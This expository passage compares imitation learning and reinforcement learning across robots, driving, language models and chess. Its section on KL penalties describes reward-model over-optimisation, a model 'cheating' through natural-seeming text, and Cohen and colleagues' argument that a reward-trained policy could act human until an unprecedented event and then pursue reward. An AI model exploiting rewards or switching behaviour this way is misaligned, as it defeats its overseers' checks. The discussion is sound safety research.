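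Most of this improvement depended on staying near the imitation model. Of the changes tested on the Ethernet task, setting β to zero reduced performance most, because the actor then had to search through all possible movements with only the critic's estimates to guide it. Without the proposal as input, the actor reached the same final performance, but it learned more slowly and the robot failed more often during training. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image-recognition network halved the throughput, which suggests that the large model's representation of the scene was useful in addition to the movements it proposed.

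Choosing ten actions at a time was also essential. The version that chose single actions could not reliably match the imitation model. At 50 actions per second, a phase of 5 to 20 seconds contains 250 to 1,000 actions but only 25 to 100 groups of ten, so information about success has to pass back through far fewer decisions.

### Is practice cheaper than more demonstrations?

Comparing a robot before and after practice measures the combined effect of the new training objective and everything else that changed. In RECAP, the later version also has hundreds of additional attempts to learn from, success labels from people, and further training that averages about 200 processor-hours per round. In some tasks it also receives human corrections, which are themselves new demonstrations.

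For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used only the robot's own attempts in the two rounds, so new demonstrations cannot explain the 50% increase in throughput. They also gave the data used to train their final model to two other learning methods, weighted cloning (which IQL uses for its policy) and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Both struggled to improve on the starting model, so extra data alone was not enough, and the learning method mattered a great deal. In another test on the same task, training on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts gave lower throughput than using all three.

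On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on the corrections that people had made during practice, as in DAgger. The model succeeded about as often as with RL Token but gained much less speed, because it was still copying people's movements. More human data may therefore be as good as practice for making a robot reliable at a fairly easy task, but imitating more of the operators' movements is unlikely to make it faster than they are.

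Neither study tested what would have happened if the operators had spent the same hours recording more demonstrations. A round of RECAP practice on T-shirts and shorts used 300 attempts of up to 200 seconds, or at most 17 hours of robot time. A round on boxes used 960 attempts of up to 600 seconds, or at most 160 hours, and people supervised 360 of those attempts to make corrections. Somebody also has to judge the results and prepare the next attempt. Demonstrations require a person to steer the robot the whole time, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes them as expensive and hard to scale. Which method is cheaper depends on how many robots one person can supervise.

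Differences in engineering also affect comparisons between methods. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that trains a small network from scratch with human corrections, failed on the Ethernet task. But its developers had run it at 10 decisions per second and limited where the arm could move, whereas Xu and colleagues ran it at 50 per second without that limit, so this result doesn't mean it would fail in the setting it was designed for. RECAP and RL Token also both come from one company, which tested them on its own robots.

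Scherer, Watson and colleagues presented *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behaviour Models with Learned Rewards* at a major machine learning conference in 2026. They call it an open question whether reinforcement learning needs less data than collecting more demonstrations. They tried to make practice more efficient by learning a reward from the demonstrations, so that the robot gets feedback at every step and not only when it succeeds.

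They choose the initial reward and value estimates so that the cloned policy is optimal under them. This prevents the early drop in performance that untrained value estimates often cause. The policy then improves as practice refines the reward. The method raised the success rate of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on all six tasks and brought it to at least 90% on five of them. It also outperformed methods that rewarded only success.

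A third option is to practise in a learned simulation. In September 2026, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, described a robot model that generates both a video of the task being completed and the movements that are supposed to complete it. The two often disagree: the video shows a cup landing in another cup, while the movements would miss. The training procedure uses this disagreement as a reward:

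1. The model generates a video and a short series of movements.
2. A second, frozen model predicts a video of what those movements would actually cause.
3. The reward is higher when the two videos match, pixel by pixel, and when the final predicted image resembles a picture of the completed task.
4. The program compares several attempts from the same starting point and makes the better movements more probable, with a limit on how far each update can go.
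5. The predicted result becomes the starting point for the next series of movements.

Training changes only the part of the model that produces movements. If the video part could also learn, the model could get a high reward by predicting an easier outcome. On four tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. The robot did not practise, although people had recorded 40 to 200 demonstrations of each task. The main risk is that the second model may predict success for movements that would fail in reality, and training would then favour those movements.

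### Driving: rare situations that the recordings barely cover

Car companies have enormous numbers of recordings of human driving, but very few of them show a collision about to happen. A cloned driver therefore has the least guidance where mistakes are most dangerous. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), working with the self-driving company Waymo, addressed this problem in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy in simulation on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, with an objective that adds two terms:

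- the log-probability of the human driver's recorded actions, as in cloning;
- the expected return under a simple reward that penalises collisions and leaving the road.

In ordinary traffic, the imitation term has more influence, because any sensible driver earns nearly the full reward and the recordings show how people behave. In a near-collision, the reward term has more influence, because the reward clearly separates good actions from bad ones and there are few recordings to copy. Consistent with this, imitation alone did well in easy situations, and the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% in the most difficult ones.

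*RAD* (2025) applied the same idea to a policy that drives from camera images. The policy is trained in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, and a cloning term keeps its driving close to people's. Its collision rate was a third that of comparable policies trained only by imitation. Neither study's reward covers courtesy or comfort, so these depend on the cloning term. Separate tests are needed to show whether the resulting driving looks human.

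### The argument for learning without human data

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should rely much less on human data. In their view, high-quality human data is running out in important fields, and imitation cannot lead to discoveries beyond what people already understand. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. The 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper had already warned that expert data can be expensive or unreliable and may limit the performance of systems trained on it.

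Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the cofounders who joined Silver that year had worked on AlphaStar, which first learned from human games.

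The evidence is mixed on whether starting from human data limits final performance. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, lost clearly to AlphaGo Zero, but it had beaten the best human players 60 to 0. The RL Token robot started from human demonstrations and still found a method of inserting a plug that none of the demonstrations used. These systems surpassed human performance because they could practise with a reward after imitating people. A strong, constant penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour could limit that improvement, which is one reason to reduce the penalty gradually, as VPT's developers did.

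In practice, a robot that starts reinforcement learning without demonstrations may never find a reward. Suppose that a robot moving at random would succeed at a 20-second task once in a million attempts. Its first success would take, on average, about 230 days of continuous practice. A robot trained by imitation that succeeds 20% of the time would need an average of 100 seconds. Qiao and colleagues point out that even an imitation-trained robot learns little from a reward for success if it fails every attempt in a batch.

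Current robot methods depend heavily on the head start from imitation. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that it mostly does what already seems best and finds new solutions through random variation in its movements or human corrections. They consider this reasonable when the imitation policy already behaves sensibly, but it would not work for a robot that had never seen the task.

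In Go, even two players who move at random produce a winner, so every game provides some information to learn from. The program also has the exact rules and can play millions of games without wearing out equipment. Simulated driving can have similar advantages. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy entirely in simulated traffic where the policy controlled every car. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training without any human driving data, yet it outperformed earlier policies on three benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers.

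That simulator could generate 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, but people still had to design the reward. Folding laundry or threading a zip tie is harder to simulate because cloth and thin plastic bend in complicated ways. A physical robot gains at most one hour of experience per hour, so learning such tasks without demonstrations would require either a far better simulator or an exploration method that first succeeds within a few hundred attempts.

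## Language models trained on human text and then on reward

Language models, like most of the robots in the previous section, learn first by imitation and then from reward. They can practise much more easily than robots, because they practise by writing text and nobody has to reset a scene between attempts. Researchers have therefore been able to compare imitation and reward closely, but they still disagree about what reward adds.

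### Writing as a series of decisions

Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that the environment does nothing except append the chosen token. A model goes through this kind of training twice, first in *pre-training* on an enormous collection of text, and then in *supervised fine-tuning* on a smaller set of prompts x and chosen answers y. Both stages maximise the average of

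log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare the objectives of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. Fine-tuning raises log π(y | x) for answers from a dataset. Reinforcement learning raises A(x, y) × log π(y | x) for answers that the model has just sampled, where the advantage A compares an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. A negative advantage makes an answer less probable.

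GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

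Many systems also subtract a KL penalty, β × KL(π‖π_ref), from the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum of this objective, given earlier for offline learning, as a Bayesian posterior, with the imitation model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) tested how far a model could get without fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. It applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The only rewards were for correct final answers to mathematics problems and computer code that passed tests, both checked by a program, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about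 5.3 million answers in all.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although it was not directly rewarded for any of this.

R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, but R1-Zero began as a model already trained to imitate 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well without a separate set of demonstrations, though its pre-training data already contained many.

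DeepSeek then built a more usable model, R1, by alternating the two kinds of training. It published scores at each stage, in percent:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
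| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and other text | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Most of the worked solutions behind Dev1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. Training a base model to imitate these solutions raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to make. Once good solutions exist, copying them passes on much of the skill and is easier than producing them.

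### Why reward can help when it adds no data

R1-Zero's improvement over cloning is not surprising, because its answer checker gave it new information. Improvement would be stranger if the reward came from data the imitator already had. Suppose people have compared pairs of summaries and marked the better one in each. An offline method called DPO trains the model directly on these pairs, making the preferred summary more probable relative to the rejected one. The alternative is to train a *reward model* to predict the preferences, then let the language model write new summaries and learn from the reward model's scores.

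Sampling new text from a model cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues proved that online training, which uses such samples, gives the same result as offline training if optimisation is perfect and the reward models and policies are equally flexible. They then compared the two methods on summarising posts, using the same data, starting model and loss function. For each prompt, the online version wrote 25 summaries, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. It clearly beat the offline version when GPT-4o judged the summaries. The lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained both on smaller fractions of the data.

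They argue that this happens because judging is often easier to learn than doing. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction. A learner that first finds a simple reward and then optimises it only has to search the policies that are best under some simple reward, while an offline learner has to search all policies. This resembles the argument in adversarial imitation theory that rewards are usually simpler than policies.

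If so, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about 1% at most. They also replaced human preferences with a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement here, although there was room to improve, since a second round of offline training helped slightly.

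Other explanations had less support. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. However, all of these experiments concern summaries, and the offline method learned from rejected answers as well as good ones, so it had more information than a model that only imitates good answers.

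### New rules and old skills

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two kinds of training on tasks whose rules changed afterwards. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum that makes 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". A model with 11 billion parameters first received some fine-tuning, and the researchers then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Accuracy under the new rules, in percent, was:

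| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation figures count single steps, while the card figures count whole games. An accuracy of 1.3% is far below what guessing would achieve, so the fine-tuned model was probably still answering with compass directions. That would be a serious failure to follow instructions, but it wouldn't prove that the model had lost its ability to reason about space. The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game were small. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

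The choice of fine-tuning data may partly explain why models trained by reinforcement learning generalize better than fine-tuned ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap, and notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers can reason better than small models trained by reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran each method with dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left earlier skills almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning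 damaged them.

The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL(original‖new). This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, regardless of training method, and 71% with language models.

The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning changes the network's outputs less. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, when shown a 4, it originally answers "4" half the time, "8" a tenth of the time, and odd digits otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers. If it only removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio of "4" to "8" the same, the network ends up answering "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17% of the time, and KL(new‖original) is 0.51. Fine-tuning on the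 label "8" also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. A method that samples the model's own answers and clones only the correct ones forgot about as little as GRPO. An offline method that used both good and bad answers, written by others, forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalty for mistakes. In the digit task, fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Cloning can also preserve old skills if the demonstrations resemble what the model would already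 have done. It is unknown whether the same relationship holds for the largest models.

### Does reward add ability or only reliability?

If reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original answers, it may only make good answers more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

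pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1, the average success rate with one attempt per problem, rises from 5% to 54%. But with 18 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model. With 128 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% of them and the trained model solves 60%.

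Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained on reward did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also assigned high probability to the reward-trained models' solutions, though that check covered only two problems.

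Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To rule this out, the researchers read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. Of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass all its tests.

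Imitating a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning had narrowed it. A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that imitation alone could have produced the skill.

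Several adjustments failed to remove the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly, as did sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its more varied starting point.

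One reply is that pass@k at large k is a poor measure of useful ability. A student who gets a proof right once in 500 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, doesn't know how to prove it. Yue and colleagues accept that the test doesn't measure practical value, and use it to find out whether the model can produce a correct solution at all.

A more serious objection is that these training runs may have been too short. One of the programming models was trained for 832 training steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model past its base. There is reason to think it could. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, so that it finds the whole solution about once in 30 billion attempts. If training on other problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%,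 the model succeeds 12% of the time. Training would then have brought a practically unreachable solution within reach, even though the base model could already produce every step.

Reward for the final answer can't start this process on the 20-step problem, because the model would never solve it. Training could instead start on two-step problems, which the base model solves 9% of the time, and move on to longer ones, an ordering called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, which contradicts the general form of the earlier conclusion. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from particular training methods rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

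In 2026 language models also solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, so nobody could have demonstrated the solutions. Models trained on human text can therefore do more than repeat what people have worked out, but this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning was responsible. Such systems may combine a larger base model, more training, a very large number of attempts, several agents working together and a program that checks proofs. Yue and colleagues found base models strongest when they had many attempts and a reliable checker. Isolating the effect of reward would require giving the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

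### What the KL penalty protects

A reward model only estimates what people want, so it is easier to exploit than a program that checks a final answer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models on an approximation of a known "real" reward. As a model moved away from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell, while training kept increasing the approximate reward. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. The KL penalty limits it by making the model stop moving away sooner.

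DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because the model being trained can learn to exploit it. For helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek had no alternative to learned reward models, but it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led to exploitation. R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty still slowed change but no longer tied R1-Zero to the original model trained to imitate human text.

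Some developers have since dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert lists three recipes from 2026 that omit it, for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax. These recipes instead limit how far the model being trained can drift from the slightly older copy that produced its practice answers. In tests for TMax, which Lambert helped to develop, a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert says developers are dropping the penalty because checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise.

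Even a strong penalty on KL divergence from the base model may not stop a model from cheating on its task. In the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one commenter suggests that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still allows natural paragraphs that lead up to cheating.

### Staying close to an imitator of people

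Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that a policy with a finite KL divergence from a trusted person's policy never does anything that person would never do. But nobody has the person's exact policy, so developers use an imitation of it, and a policy close to the imitation can still do things the person would never do.

Suppose the person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is very good by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.01. If a trained policy has the same probabilities as the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero but KL(policy‖person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

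Such gaps are hard to avoid in new situations. An imitator that has seen only ordinary situations can't tell whether people would keep acting normally after an event that has never happened before. A careful imitator gives some weight to many hypotheses, and more to simple ones. One simple hypothesis is "act like a person until this event, then do whatever earns the most reward". If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis that people continue as before. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until then.

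A policy trained on reward can take up this hypothesis by switching once, which adds 20 × log 2, or about 14, to its divergence. Over 10,000 tokens that is 0.0014 per token, which would look negligible in training. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. The upper bound on the divergence needed for near-optimal reward depends on how simple the event and the goal are. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but so slowly that the safe limit on divergence hardly rises.

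The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and the researchers set a strict limit on the KL divergence over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently.

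A limit of 10 allows the policy to concentrate on behaviour that the imitator shows in roughly one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, so the policy had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the model from before reward training over the version with a limit of 10 in 84.7% of comparisons, and over the version with a limit of 20 in 88.7%.

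This supports only part of the argument. The teacher's silence was simple and unlike human behaviour, but a crude reward made it the best strategy, and nothing dangerous happened. The researchers also discarded one of four runs with the lower limit because it had not learned to earn much reward. Real language models are not ideal predictors, and the proof doesn't establish how much weight they give to harmful behaviour that people never show.

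Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 10%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the true model of the person, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model.

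In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One reply is that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. But rewards extend further than behaviour, because people can judge results far beyond their own abilities. For example, they could reasonably reward a program for curing malaria even if it took some steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe.

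The theorem does not exactly cover the 2026 recipes without a KL penalty, but that does not make them safer. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers still tends to keep it near its starting point. That starting point is also an imperfect imitation of people. Without a penalty, no term in the objective limits how far the model can move from it if moving further earns more reward.

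## Studies of how human-like the learned behaviour is

A policy that stays close to an imitation of people may still behave differently from them, so researchers also compare its behaviour directly with human behaviour. For example, a policy may predict people's next actions well but fail to match the statistics of their behaviour or to convince human judges that it is human.

### How the measures can disagree

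Suppose that when the plug is at the rim, operators tilt it 70% of the time and push it 30% of the time, with no visible sign of which they will do. An arm that always tilts predicts the operator's action 70% of the time, the best possible score, yet it never pushes. An arm that chooses at random, tilting 70% of the time and pushing 30%, matches the operators' statistics exactly but predicts only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of their actions. A judge would see nothing odd in one attempt by the first arm but might notice after watching 50 that it never pushes.

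Chess researchers usually report *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the person played. Some also report *expected accuracy*, the average probability the policy gave to the person's move. Both arms score 0.70 on move-matching accuracy, because tilting is the most probable action for each. On expected accuracy, the arm that always tilts scores 0.70 and the arm with the right frequencies scores 0.58. The cloning objective is highest for the arm with the right frequencies, so it is the better measure when the whole range of behaviour matters.

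### Predicting chess moves

Chess websites give ordinary players a fair chance against an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. The weakened engine can get the same results as a person while playing different moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 such versions of Stockfish on online games by players rated from 1100 to 1999. The versions matched the players' moves only 33% to 41% of the time. All of them matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the version that looked furthest ahead matched even weak players' moves most often.

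Leela, an open copy of the self-taught program AlphaZero, matched up to 46% of human players' chess moves, more than Stockfish did. This fits commentators' descriptions of AlphaZero's style as more human than that of earlier engines. But no version of Leela captured a particular level of skill. One version, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's program, Maia, uses a network like Leela's but learned by imitating human moves. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Each version's highest accuracy at predicting human moves was between 50.8% and 52.9%, and it was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

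*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine copies with a single network that receives both players' ratings. The most accurate program so far is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built with a network design unrelated to the ChessFormer discussed earlier. They compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Program | Year | Human moves matched |
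|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the copy nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | – | 53.7% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from giving the program more information. Maia-2 is given only the current position, while Allie is given the whole game so far. Maia-3 became much more accurate when it was also given the previous seven positions, probably because earlier moves show what a player is planning. Extending this to 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

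No program can predict human chess moves with 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating play different moves in the same position. The highest possible accuracy is the average share of players who choose the most common move, given the program's inputs. That share is hard to measure because most middlegame positions occur only once.

In May 2026, Siu and Istead introduced *UniMaia*, a chess program that imitates a player the user describes in ordinary language. They froze a strong chess network that matched 41.3% of human moves and trained additional layers to adjust its choices to fit the description. This raised accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 56.4% for Allie in the same test. The strong network still influences the result, so the program partly returns to stronger play when the description asks for a rating far below those in the training data. Siu and Istead did not test whether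 people find the program's play human-like, and they warn that the accuracy scores may not show this.

Move-matching is also a poor measure of individual style. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that could reliably identify players from a few of their games, so players have recognisable habits. Yet *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on individual players' games raised its mean accuracy by only 0.5%. Most moves in a game are probably ones that many players would choose, so a program can predict most of a player's moves without capturing what is distinctive about that player.

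### What a simulated weak player knows

A program that makes a beginner's mistakes may still have knowledge that a beginner lacks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy barely changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating.

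This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network could use it to choose a good move. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into moves. When imitating players rated below 1200, Maia-2 then chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%.

The retraining used the best moves as targets, so some of the gain could be new learning in the last layer. Two other results make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. A last layer trained only on activity from the highest rating kept most of the gain at lower ratings. Strengthening internal features related to the relevant concept, without any retraining, raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. A teacher who uses such a program to simulate a student therefore can't assume that its mistakes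 have the same causes as the student's.

### Searching while staying close to human play

Chess programs trained by imitation have trouble copying strong players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest Maia, at a low temperature, seems to outplay the people it copies, as ChessFormer did. The strongest Maia is hundreds of rating points weaker than the people it copies, except in very fast games. Strong players look ahead, and a network that picks a move without doing so has trouble reproducing the moves they find.

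McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that tree search made Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how strongly the human policy guides the search. At each step, their search explores the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × π_ref(a | s) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a)

where π_ref is the policy cloned from people. Suppose that after 16 visits to a position, the search has tried move A nine times and move B once, and people play A 60% of the time and B 5%. The second term is then 0.24c for A and 0.10c for B. With c = 2, the search tries B next only if B's estimated value is at least 0.28 higher than A's. With c = 0.5, a lead of 0.07 is enough.

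The program finally plays each move in proportion to its visits. Jacob and colleagues cite a proof that this is approximately the same as maximising the expected Q-value with a KL penalty for leaving π_ref, where a larger c means a stronger penalty. They used 50 simulated continuations per move and measured how often the program's top choice matched the human move, in percent:

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
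|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A moderate penalty improved prediction in every row, and in chess the best setting gave the search more influence for stronger players. The search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings, a program predicted people better than the version without search and won more than 90% of its games against it. At c = 0.5, the penalty was too weak, and predictions were worse than without search.

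Jacob and colleagues then developed a method called *piKL* for games in which players move at the same time. They tested it on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players give orders to their armies simultaneously, in a version without negotiation. On each turn, the program works as follows:

1. A network cloned from human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each combination of the players' choices would be for each player.
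3. The program simulates many rounds of this one turn. In each round, every simulated player picks a set of orders, and the program updates the average value of each alternative against what the others picked.
4. Each simulated player shifts towards orders with higher average values, with a KL penalty for leaving the human policy.
5. The program plays according to its average policy over all the rounds.

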